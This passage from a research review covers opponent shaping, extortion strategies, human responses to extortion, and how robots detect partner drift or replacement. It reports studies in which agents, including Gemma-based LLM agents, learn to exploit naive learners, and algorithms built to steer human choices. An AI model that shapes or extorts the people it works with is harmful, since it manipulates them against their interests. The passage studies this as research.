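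Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, learns how to shape by trial and error. It treats a whole episode of the game as one step in a larger "meta-game". Before each episode, a meta-policy $m$ chooses the ego agent's policy. After the episode, the other agent updates by its own learning rule $g$. The aim is to find the $m$ that maximises total value over many episodes:

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k} V_1(\theta_1^k,\theta_2^k)\Bigr],\qquad \theta_1^{k+1}\sim m(\cdot\mid\theta_1^k,\theta_2^k),\qquad \theta_2^{k+1}=g(\theta_1^k,\theta_2^k).$$

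M-FOS does not require access to the other agent's learning rule $g$ or differentiation through it, but $g$ must stay the same. One agent learns fast, updating after every episode, while the other updates its meta-policy only after a long series of episodes (100 in the matrix games). Because a naive learner changes its policy by a fixed rule, an agent that tracks the learner's parameters can predict it, just as a player that remembers one round can predict tit-for-tat.

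The longer horizon made a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, whereas LOLA averaged −1.30 and the learner −1.52. The learner would have done better against M-FOS by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it moderately and defecting outright, and the learner's steps were too small for it to catch up.

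Pairs of M-FOS agents scored −1.01, nearly full cooperation, but only when training began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the design into a single recurrent network, SHAPER, which chooses moves directly and keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

### From extortion to cooperation

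Agents trained to exploit others end up cooperating. The explanation involves extortionate strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. A player using such a strategy rewards the other player for cooperating but keeps most of the gains.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, from 1 for a lone cooperator to 4 for a lone defector, the extortioner might cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. Cooperating lowers the other player's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises it by an average of $5/7\times2\approx1.43$ in the next. A player who cares only about its own payoff should therefore always cooperate. It then averages 2.43 per round, more than the 2 from mutual defection, while the extortioner averages 3.29. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is exactly three times the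 other player's.

Two such extortioners would soon fall into mutual defection, because neither cooperates after a defection. But each rewards the other's cooperation, so if both keep learning, both have a reason to cooperate more.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, tested this explanation in the prisoner's dilemma. Learning-aware agents, which could observe others learning, learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups with only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because no agent updated fast enough for the others to see how their actions affected its learning.

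The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate when each looks a few learning steps ahead but do badly when each looks many steps ahead. Each agent simulates the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's actual parameters. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real agent, which can itself extort. After many steps, the simulated learner has become compliant and no longer resembles the real agent, so both agents try to extort and neither gives in.

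Meulemans and colleagues also derived COALA-PG, a training method that needs no access to the other agent's parameters. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game affects the learner's later behaviour in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the remaining reward from its own game plus the later rewards from every game in the batch, with both on the same scale. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. When the researchers trained the same network with M-FOS's update, the whole group ended up defecting.

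Shaping can leave the other learner better off. In a game where players harvest apples and must clean a polluted river to keep the apples growing, COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples and fewer attacks.

### Cooperation without separate fast and slow learners

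Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can play both roles. It adapts quickly within a game by basing its moves on the history so far, while its network weights stay fixed, and learns slowly between games as training updates those weights.

Their agents were recurrent networks playing a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played another learning agent in half of its training episodes and a "tabular" player in the other half. The tabular player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments, but here they were drawn at random and then fixed. Agents had to work out which kind of player they faced from its moves.

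With this mixture, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms. One was a standard actor-critic method, and the other trained a network to predict the game and used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead.

When Weis and colleagues removed the tabular players from the set-up, the agents ended up defecting. The agents also defected if they were told at the start whether they faced another learner and, if not, the tabular player's exact probabilities. An agent with that information doesn't need to infer anything about its opponent, so it presumably doesn't develop the flexible behaviour that others could shape.

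To trace the cause, the researchers trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against tabular players learned to identify each one and move towards a best response within the game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, since the frozen one would adapt to whatever it did. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

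The last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method, whose agents moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs fell back into defection. The tabular players kept the same probabilities throughout, so the agents practised identifying unfamiliar strategies but never had to adapt to a tabular player whose strategy drifted.

### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked whether language models can also shape each other's learning. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, with reinforcement learning. Each copy chose a move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", with no written reasoning or conversation.

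Their method, ShapeLLM, again uses a fast learner and a slow one. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive model saw the rules and the last round, and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome in the trial, and updated only when the trial ended. The researchers ran each shaping experiment with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 more games. The table gives average rewards per round.

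| Game | Two naive models | Shaper | Naive model with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The Stag Hunt result is the most relevant to working with a partner. Two hunters do best if both go for a stag, but a hunter who does so alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on hares, but with one, every pair learned to hunt stags. In a prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, and the pairs learned to cooperate.

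Giving one model the extra history without the slower update schedule did not produce shaping. The shaper also succeeded against models that started with about a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, however, the naive model earned 0.10, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The shaper had led it to a policy far from a best response. A model that almost never tries defecting gets little evidence that defecting would earn more, which may be why it kept that policy. A person losing this heavily would probably try something else much sooner.

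### What the shaper needs to know

For learning-aware methods in general, the earlier table of remedies listed network parameters as the requirement. That is true of LOLA, but several newer methods need less once training is over:

| Method | What it uses about the other learner |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Its observed moves and payoffs, and an assumed learning rule |
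| M-FOS | Its policy in matrix games, or the play and both players' rewards in the Coin Game |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | The history of play |
| DUOS | Its observed moves |

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find DUOS, an update rule that adjusts the ego agent's policy after every 20-round match, based only on its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS increased its cooperation from about half of the rounds to 92.9% by the end of 50 matches, while the agent using DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%.

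To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues reran the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy alone therefore wasn't enough to produce cooperation, and the learner had to experience the policy changes that led up to it.

DUOS had the best average score in a tournament across five games, but its success varied. In the Coin Game, its rule could only rescale an ordinary learning step, so it behaved like a plain learner and did no shaping.

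### Can these methods shape people?

People have no parameters that a robot could read, so LOLA can't be used with them in its original form. Estimating a person's current policy from their moves would not be enough, because LOLA also has to predict how that policy will change. SHAPER and DUOS avoid this problem during use, but they first have to train with many learners. Lee and colleagues trained one version of DUOS on 256,000 simulated lifetimes of the prisoner's dilemma. To train such a method for people, a designer would need simulated people who learn realistically. The model of human play that Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked would be unsuitable because it never learns.

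Experiments give some idea of how far people depart from naive learners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played about 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, without being told whether their opponent was a computer. Two programs were extortionate. The stronger one cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, 54% of the time after exploiting the student, and never after the student defected. The other two, called "generous", also rewarded cooperation but let the student earn at least as much as they did.

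Students would have maximised their expected earnings against all four programs by always cooperating, but they cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs. The extortioners earned about €0.19 and €0.21 per round, more than the students they faced but less than the generous programs, which earned about €0.24 each. A naive learner with enough time should end up always cooperating, and the extortioners should then earn the most.

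In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners didn't cooperate at all. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a student about €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' reduced cooperation as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions.

The gap may also have arisen because some students found it harder to learn how the extortionate programs worked. Those programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so students had to cooperate first to discover that cooperating raised their payoff. The generous programs opened by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. The students also had only 60 rounds to learn, much less experience than the simulated learners get.

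People don't always resist extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy was a best response to the other's. In other games, these attempts made cooperation break down. Extortion also paid off for players in the stronger position in the partner-replacement treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where they earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not. But in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion was profitable only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus.

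None of these experiments paired people with a program that had learned to shape its partner's learning. They tested the assumption behind extortion that the other player will try to increase its own reward, and people often did not. A robot that shares its partner's goals has less reason to provoke this kind of resistance, but it still needs to predict how the partner will respond.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a more direct test of shaping, a competition to see whether models of human choice are accurate enough to engineer behaviour. Each participant would make 100 choices between two options, and competing algorithms would decide when each option gave a reward. Every algorithm had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option while steering people towards one of them.

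The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, which got people to choose the target option 69.8% of the time. The algorithm placed rewards on that option in a simple pattern, with slowly growing gaps between them. If someone tried the other option, the pattern paused until they came back. The algorithm put most of the other option's rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to choose it, such as when they seemed committed to the target.

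Its designers started from the idea that people like regularity for its own sake, not from a precise model of how people learn from rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that models based only on reward may be incomplete. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) also departs from the usual model of the learner by shaping another agent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters, but its experiments used artificial agents. Robots can also influence people by using learned latent dynamics to predict how a partner's strategy will change, without assuming that the partner follows a gradient.

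Being shaped led participants in the competition to find fewer rewards. Among those who faced the winning algorithm, people who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards, while the rest averaged 24.6.

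## How do human drift and a change of partner differ from non-stationarity among learning agents?

Opponent shaping relies on the other learner changing in a regular way. M-FOS, for example, can steer a naive learner only because the learner's update rule stays the same. A person can switch to a different way of responding to a robot, or a colleague can take over from them. The robot should respond differently in each case.

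### Strategy, rule and person

Parekh and Losey write the partner's strategy in the next interaction as

$$z^{i+1}=f_p(z^i,\tau^i).$$

Here $z^i$ is the partner's latent strategy in interaction $i$, and $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of that interaction (its states, actions and rewards). The latent dynamics $f_p$ is the rule that takes the partner from one strategy to the next, and $p$ indicates which rule the partner is using.

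They tested this with a game of tag, in which one player hides somewhere on a circle and the robot, which can't see the hider, tries to finish each round as close as possible. The hiding place is $z$. It can change in three ways:

- The strategy changes under a fixed rule. A hider who always moves 5 degrees clockwise does so again.
- The rule changes. The same hider starts moving anticlockwise, or starts running from wherever the robot finished last time.
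- The person changes. Someone else takes over, with their own hiding place and their own rule.

These levels are separate from the distinction between slow and abrupt adaptation, which depends only on how far a policy moves. A hider who jumps halfway round the circle every round makes large changes while following a fixed rule. A hider who switches from 5-degree to 6-degree steps has changed the rule, but the robot would barely detect the difference at first.

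In Parekh and Losey's formalism, a changed rule and a new person are both a new value of $p$, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The robot never learns when this happens or why. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) call the two cases "equivalent from the ego agent's point of view". A single algorithm can then handle both.

The equation fits a replacement less well than a changed rule, though, because a replacement resets the strategy as well as the rule. The equation's inputs are the strategy $z^i$ and the interaction $\tau^i$, but a newcomer neither used that strategy nor took part in that interaction. If a hider at 100 degrees changes direction, the next hiding place will still be near 100 degrees, but a new hider could start anywhere.

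The two also differ in what causes them. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, add an equation for how the rule itself changes. With $s$ for the state, $a$ for the robot's action and $b$ for the person's, they write

$$z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a^t,b^t,z^t,\phi^t),\qquad \phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a^t,b^t,\phi^t).$$

The parameters $\phi$ describe the person's current rule, much as $p$ does above, and $t$ can count either timesteps or whole interactions. Suppose a driver slows down whenever a robot car merges in front, but after many merges starts to speed up and close the gap instead. The robot's own behaviour caused the new rule, so a robot that models $g_l$ could anticipate it. Parekh and Losey's random draws leave out this cause. When one partner replaces another, there is usually no such cause to model, because a factory's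 rota, for example, doesn't depend on how the robot behaved.

Whether a change counts as a change of strategy or of rule depends partly on how much the robot remembers. Sagheb and colleagues simulated a driver who normally reacts to the robot car, but takes the initiative once the robot has merged in front in more than three of the last six interactions, and goes back to reacting after a crash. To a robot that remembers only one interaction, this driver's rule seems to change. A robot that also kept track of recent merges and crashes could describe the driver with one fixed rule, just as tit-for-tat is stationary for a learner that remembers the last round. More memory doesn't help in the same way when the partner is replaced, because past interactions don't determine who the next partner will be.

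### How people differ from learning algorithms

People also change for reasons that have no counterpart in a learning algorithm. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, review systems that adapt to a partner's goals, attitude to risk, physical condition and other traits. One robot in their review measures a person's muscle activity and takes over more of the effort once fatigue passes a threshold. The person would tire whatever strategy the robot used, and would usually recover by the next day.

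Some people are still learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a robot that helps such a person, and argues that the robot will infer the wrong preferences if it assumes the person already chooses optimally. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives the example of someone labelling images who understands the instructions better after seeing more images. It finds evidence that assuming fixed behaviour does harm when the person is learning.

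More surprisingly, it found that people who are still learning can be more informative than people whose behaviour has settled. A listener who always plays jazz reveals only that jazz is their favourite, while one who tries metal once, plays pop for a week and then settles on jazz also gives some evidence of how much they like metal and pop. Drift can therefore be useful evidence, as long as the robot models it as learning and doesn't average over it.

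The table compares the typical cases. Individual partners will vary, especially in the middle column.

| | Algorithms that learn together | One person who drifts | A new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of change | Updates meant to raise reward | Learning, tiredness, new preferences, reactions to the agent | Someone else takes over |
| Speed | Usually small steps, set by a learning rate | Gradual or sudden | Immediate |
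| Dependence on the ego agent's behaviour | High, since each learns from their joint play | High for reactions to the agent, low for tiredness | Usually none |
| Recurrence | Possible, if learning goes in cycles | Likely for tiredness, uncertain for learned habits | Common where staff rotate |
| Data per partner | Often thousands of games | Tens to hundreds of interactions in the experiments below | None at first |
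| Access to the other's learning rule | Possible, if one designer wrote both | None | None |

The last two rows rule out many of the earlier methods. LOLA needs the other agent's learning rule, and Parekh and Losey list this among the assumptions they wanted to avoid. Their simulated robots also had far more practice than a person could provide. In one simulation, a robot played 30,000 rounds of tag against about 300 hiders, or roughly 100 rounds each. In the tower-building experiment, each person completed only 30 interactions with each algorithm.

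### What a robot should do after a surprise

An example shows why the levels call for different responses. Suppose a hider moves 5 degrees every round and has just reached 100 degrees. One robot predicts the next hiding place by averaging the last ten, which run from 55 to 100 degrees, so it predicts 77.5. The hider goes to 105, which puts the prediction 27.5 degrees behind, and the lag will stay the same for as long as the hider keeps moving this way. Averaging only the last two positions would cut the lag to 7.5 degrees but not remove it.

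A second robot models the hider's movement by adding the latest step to the latest position. It predicts 105 degrees and is exactly right. Real hiders move less regularly, and a step estimated from only two positions magnifies random variation that an average would smooth out. The robot could estimate the step from more rounds, but it would then take longer to notice a new rule.

Now suppose the hider at 100 degrees leaves, and a new one hides at 200 degrees and stays there. The averaging robot is off by 122.5 degrees at first and by 55 degrees after five rounds with the new hider. It is right only after ten rounds, when the last of the old positions has dropped out of the average.

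The second robot makes a different mistake. After one round with the new hider, it treats the jump from 100 to 200 degrees as a step and predicts 300. After a second round, it has two positions from the new hider and correctly predicts 200. If it had known that the hider had been replaced, it could have ignored the jump, assumed the new hider would stay put until it saw movement, and predicted correctly a round earlier.

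If the original hider had reversed direction at 100 degrees, the next position would have been 95. The second robot would have been wrong by 10 degrees once and then right again. Discarding all the old data would have been a mistake, because the hider's last position was still an excellent guide to the next one. A robot that can't tell a new rule from a new person has to respond to both in the same way.

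### Conventions belong to a pair

In a longer task, the robot also has to decide what to do about its conventions. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) separate what the task requires of everyone from the conventions that one pair of partners happens to have settled on. For example, a basketball player who joins a new team still knows how to dribble but has to learn the team's hand signals.

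They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of four options and score a point if they choose the same good one. Sometimes only one option is good, so the task determines the choice, but sometimes two are, and the players need a convention for which to choose.

Their agent has one neural network module for the task and another for each partner. In state $s$ with partner $i$, it takes action $a$ with probability

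$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g^p_i(a\mid z),$$

where $g^t$ is the task module's output, $g^p_i$ is the partner module's, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this formula, $z$ is a summary of the state that the task module passes to the partner module, not the partner's latent strategy.

Many pairs of modules could produce the same product, so nothing so far ensures that each module learns its intended part. Shih and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pulls the task module towards the average of the agent's policies for all its partners. If all partners require the same action, the task module learns that action, and if they require different ones, it spreads its probability over the actions that work with at least one partner.

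Suppose options 2 and 4 are both good and partners favour them equally. The task module gives each a probability of 0.5. For a partner who prefers option 2, the partner module might give 0.7 to option 2 and 0.1 to each of the others. Multiplying the two modules' probabilities gives 0.35 for option 2, 0.05 for option 4 and 0 for the rest, so the agent chooses option 2 with probability 0.35/0.40, or 0.875.

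When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps its task module and starts a new partner module. If the new module has no preference yet, the agent chooses between options 2 and 4 at random and matches the new partner half of the time. An agent that relearned everything would at first match only a quarter of the time. If only one option is good, the agent that kept its task module would succeed immediately, while the other would still succeed a quarter of the time at first.

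A robot that confuses drift with a change of partner could make either of two errors. Suppose a familiar worker speeds up but still expects the robot to pass parts from the left. If the robot treats the worker as a new person, it discards a convention that still works. If a new worker arrives and the robot treats the change as drift, it will keep passing parts from the left to someone who never agreed to that.

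Shih and colleagues avoid both errors by telling the agent who its partner is, but they assume that each partner's conventions stay fixed, so their agent has no model of drift. Parekh and Losey model drift but don't tell the robot who its partner is. A workplace robot would probably need both a model of drift and its partner's identity, perhaps with a separate module for each person and a way for each module to change over time.

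Their model also makes the restrictive assumption that a partner's choice in one state reveals nothing about their choices in others. A newcomer who picks the leftmost good option twice may well do so again, but an agent that assumes this can't use the pattern.

### Do people carry conventions over?

Shih and colleagues ran an online study with 23 pairs to check whether people keep their conventions when the task changes. The partners sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choices after each try, but could not otherwise communicate. Each pair had five tries at three versions of the game, one with a single good option and two with a pair of good options. Immediately afterwards, the same pairs played three new versions.

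Two of the new versions again had two good options. One had the same two options as before, so the pair's convention still applied, and the other had different ones. On their first try, people coordinated much better when the options were the same. The existing convention probably explains this, since both versions were equally ambiguous to a stranger.

This supports keeping conventions when only the task changes. It is weaker evidence about robot partners, because every partner was human, and about lasting memory, because the second task immediately followed the first. People may give up a convention more readily with a machine, or forget it after a few days.

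### Remembering a partner who returns

Parekh and colleagues point out that retraining a robot from scratch for every new partner can take thousands of interactions, and that the retrained robot may then fail with its original partners. Retraining also discards skills the robot needs with every partner. In their tower task, for instance, the robot has to know how to push blocks across the table whatever order the person builds in.

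In simulation, Parekh and Losey tested whether the robot remembered earlier hiders. After the 30,000 rounds of tag against about 300 hiders, they froze the robot's networks and brought back the first five hiders for 1,000 rounds each. The robot, which used their RILI algorithm, earned rewards close to those of an ideal robot that always knew the hiding place. Two earlier algorithms, which assumed that every hider follows the same rule, did little better than a robot with no model of the hider.

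It isn't clear how much of this success required memory of those five hiders. Each hider in this simulation moved by one fixed step, drawn at random from the whole circle. With about 300 hiders, most would have had a step within about a degree of another hider's. The robot could therefore have done well with the first five by learning the full range of steps, even if it had retained nothing specific to them. Real people would be a harder test of memory, because their habits differ in more than one number.

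In many workplaces, the robot could identify who has arrived from a badge or a login. It could then load what it had stored about that person and would need to work out only what had changed since. After a month's absence, the stored strategy $z$ would probably be out of date, but the person's rule and conventions might still hold.

### How people change over repeated play

The clearest measurements of change come from a driving experiment in Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Participants shared a simulated road with a robot car designed to slow them down without crashing. Its controller modelled each encounter as a game in which the car moved first and the person then made the best reply. Under this model, people would keep responding to the same behaviour in the same way.

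Each participant met the robot car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. The 10 in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They had first practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, which makes it less likely that later changes were just improved driving.

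Online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, overall and at two of the three settings, the highway and the intersection. The change at the roundabout was not significant (p = 0.248), perhaps because people rarely yielded there from the start. In-person drivers got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first in all three settings.

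The experiment shows that people's responses to the same car changed within 36 encounters, but not that their underlying rule changed. A driver could follow one rule throughout, such as "predict what the car will do from everything seen so far, then take the fastest safe route", and still yield less as the predictions improved. The same paper gives this explanation some support. When people crossed paths with a delivery drone over 25 interactions, the results suggested that a less predictable drone kept its influence for longer.

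People in these driving games had a reason to resist, because they lost points by yielding. Partners with a shared goal might change less, or in other ways. In Overcooked, for example, a person might gradually take over more deliveries from an AI partner without changing the team's score, and a designer who watched only the score would miss the change.

People's attitudes towards a robot can also shift. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants repeatedly chose which robot they would rather work with, and their preferences moved towards a predictive robot over the trials. These choices don't measure how participants played.

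Parekh and Losey's experiments with people provide less evidence about drift than their subject suggests. In the tower-building experiment, they deliberately limited drift by asking all 11 participants to pick a pattern and keep to it. One participant changed anyway, cycling through the blocks with one algorithm and working inwards from the ends with the other. RILI did worse than the older algorithm only with this participant.

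Their tag experiment gave 22 people more freedom, and each algorithm played 15,000 rounds, or about 680 per person. The robot kept learning from one participant to the next without being told that it had a new partner. RILI caught people 37% more often than the older algorithm. But this figure combines rounds in which a hider moved as usual, changed their habits or had just replaced someone else, so it doesn't show how well the robot handled each case.

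In early trials of this game, people always evaded the robot by going to the opposite side of the circle. Parekh and Losey then limited each move to a quarter of the circle to encourage more varied play, so the variety in the final data is partly due to this rule.

A person's strategy can also depend on their partner. In *Adaptation in Human-Autonomy Teamwork*, Sycara, Hughes and colleagues (2020) paired participants with different partners in a cooperative task and found that the team members who adapted the most improved their team's performance. A robot that models someone as a fixed type based on how they worked with somebody else may therefore start with the wrong model.

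### Simulated drift

Researchers who model both gradual and sudden human change often test their models on simulated people. In *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) propose that preferences can drift gradually, jump in steps, or do both. Their method estimates a person's preferences from short windows of behaviour and looks for large differences between successive estimates. In a simulated environment, it tracked changing preferences and improved team performance. This shows that the method can follow such changes, but not how often people's preferences drift or jump.

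Some tests also simulate drift by replacing the partner. *CooT* (2025), which introduces an agent for Overcooked, motivates one experiment by noting that people often change strategy mid-task. The experiment then swaps one simulated partner for another, for example replacing a cook rewarded for standing still with one penalised for it. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average to reach its usual score with the new partner. A person who changed strategy might keep some old habits, which could make adapting easier, or change gradually, which could make the change harder to notice.

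There is even less evidence on longer periods. The driving study covered 36 encounters per person and the tower study lasted less than an hour, so neither can show how a worker's habits change over months. An experiment could separate drift from replacement by pairing the same robot with people who return after a few weeks and with new people, then comparing how quickly each pair coordinates. If returning partners did no better than new ones, storing a separate model of each person would have little value.

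## How can an agent detect that its partner has switched strategy?

If an agent receives no signal when its partner switches strategy, it has to infer the switch from what it observes, such as the partner's actions or its own rewards. Context detection assumes that the partner is always in one of several stationary modes. The agent then has to work out which mode is current and notice when it changes.

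### Switching among known modes

*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, introduced the hidden-mode MDP, described earlier as a model of a player who switches among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Bully. The paper's main example is a lift controller. Passengers follow one pattern in the morning rush, another in the evening rush and a third at quieter times. The controller receives their requests but can't directly observe which pattern they are following.

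Each mode $m$ has its own transition function $Y_m(s,a,s')$ and its own rewards. After each step, the mode changes from $m$ to $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$. If the agent assigns probability $b_t(m)$ to mode $m$, takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then observes $s'$, its new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(n)\propto\sum_m b_t(m)\,Y_m(s,a,s')\,X_{mn}.$$

The factor $Y_m$ gives more weight to modes that predicted the new state well, and $X_{mn}$ then moves some probability between modes to allow for a switch. The agent registers a switch through this change in belief, without a separate detector. If an old mode returns, the agent still has its model of that mode, so the belief can move back without relearning.

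In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a hidden-mode MDP also became accurate with less data than a general model with the same hidden information. They tested it on a road with one lane closed, where two traffic lights take turns letting cars through. With eight states, two actions and three traffic patterns, the hidden-mode MDP has 393 parameters, while the general model has 1,152.

Two of its assumptions fit human partners poorly. The designer must know the number of modes in advance, and the agent's actions can't affect when the mode changes. A worker who adopts a new routine because the robot keeps getting in the way violates the second assumption. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the switching probabilities depend on the agent's actions in such cases.

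A fixed switching probability also implies odd durations. At 1% per step, a mode lasts 100 steps on average, but the most likely duration is one step. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a later version of the model that draws each mode's duration when the mode begins, which would suit a partner who works in regular shifts.

### Adding new modes

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *RL-CD*, removed the need to know the number of modes. RL-CD (reinforcement learning with context detection) keeps a list of models, each with its own estimates of transitions and rewards. At every step, it scores the models by how well they fit recent experience and uses the best one. If they all fit badly, it starts a new model.

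Suppose a robot has one model of a worker's morning routine and another of the afternoon routine. If the worker begins a third routine, the prediction errors of both models stay high, so RL-CD adds a third model. When the morning routine returns, the morning model predicts best again and the robot can reuse it. Detecting a switch is difficult because random variation also causes prediction errors. Da Silva and colleagues were still developing a version that could handle noisy environments, and people's behaviour is usually noisy.

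DriftER, one of the algorithms in the survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, keeps only one model of the other player, which it uses both to choose its policy and to predict the player's next move. When the rate of wrong predictions rises, it infers a switch and learns a new model. It is guaranteed to detect switches with high probability, but if the player goes back to an old strategy, DriftER has to learn it again.

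Bayesian policy reuse (BPR) began as a solution to a different problem, that of brief interactions with unfamiliar users. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, give the example of a museum display that responds to gestures and speech. Visitors may walk away if it takes too long to adjust to them, so there is no time to learn a policy from scratch. Instead, the display has a library of ready-made policies and a record of how well each one works with each known type of user. After using policy $\pi$ for an episode and observing a signal $\sigma$, such as its reward, it updates its belief about each type $x$:

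$$\beta^t(x)\propto P(\sigma\mid x,\pi)\,\beta^{t-1}(x).$$

Suppose passing parts from the left works 90% of the time with one type of worker and 30% with another. One success triples the odds that the robot faces the first type. One failure, which has probability 10% with the first type and 70% with the second, multiplies the odds of the second type by seven. The robot also learns whether to try passing from the right before it has done so. Rosman and colleagues put two users in the same type if each policy in the library performs about as well with one as with the other, so the agent ignores differences that wouldn't affect its choice.

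BPR+ extends this method to opponents who switch strategies. It starts with no models or policies and learns them during play. It treats a drop in performance as a sign of a switch and stores what it has learned in case an earlier strategy returns.

| Method | What it stores | What triggers a switch | What happens if an old strategy returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode MDP | One MDP per mode, and the switching probabilities | No separate trigger, as the belief moves at every step | The belief moves back |
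| RL-CD | A growing list of models | Another model fits better, or none fits well | Its old model fits best again |
| DriftER | One model of the current strategy | More wrong predictions | It learns the strategy again |
| BPR | Policies and their results with each type | Accumulated evidence for another type | The belief recovers, often slowly |
| BPR+ | The models and policies learned so far | A drop in performance | It reuses the stored policy |

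The agent's own behaviour can hide a switch from any of these methods. If a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always defects against Bully, and the opponent then changes to tit-for-tat, both keep defecting, as in the earlier example with fictitious play. The learner's predictions and rewards stay the same, so it cannot detect the switch.

To find such changes, an agent has to keep testing actions it has stopped using. R-max#, another algorithm in the survey, does this by assuming that any action it hasn't tried recently will earn the highest possible reward. In the example, the learner would then cooperate and discover that the opponent reciprocates. If the opponent were still playing Bully, each test would reduce the learner's reward by 1.

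### How certainty slows detection

The BPR update has no term for switching, so an agent with a lot of evidence for one type can be slow to change its belief. Suppose a worker is either type A, who hands over parts from the left 80% of the time, or type B, who does so 20% of the time. Each hand-over is four times as likely under one type as the other. If the robot starts with even odds and sees 20 hand-overs from the left, the odds of type A become $4^{20}$ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

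If the worker then switches to type B, each hand-over from the right divides these odds by four. The robot needs 20 of them to return to even odds and one more to favour type B. After 1,000 hand-overs from the left, it would need 1,001 from the right to favour type B.

A filter that allows for switching avoids this. Before each observation, it moves 1% of each type's probability to the other. If $p$ is the probability of type A, this step gives

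$$p'=0.99\,p+0.01\,(1-p),$$

and the filter then applies the usual Bayesian update to $p'$. However long the worker acts like type A, the odds can't rise above about 297 to 1. Once hand-overs start coming from the right, the probability of type B goes from 0.3% to 5%, then 20%, then 51%. The robot therefore favours type B after three contrary hand-overs instead of 21.

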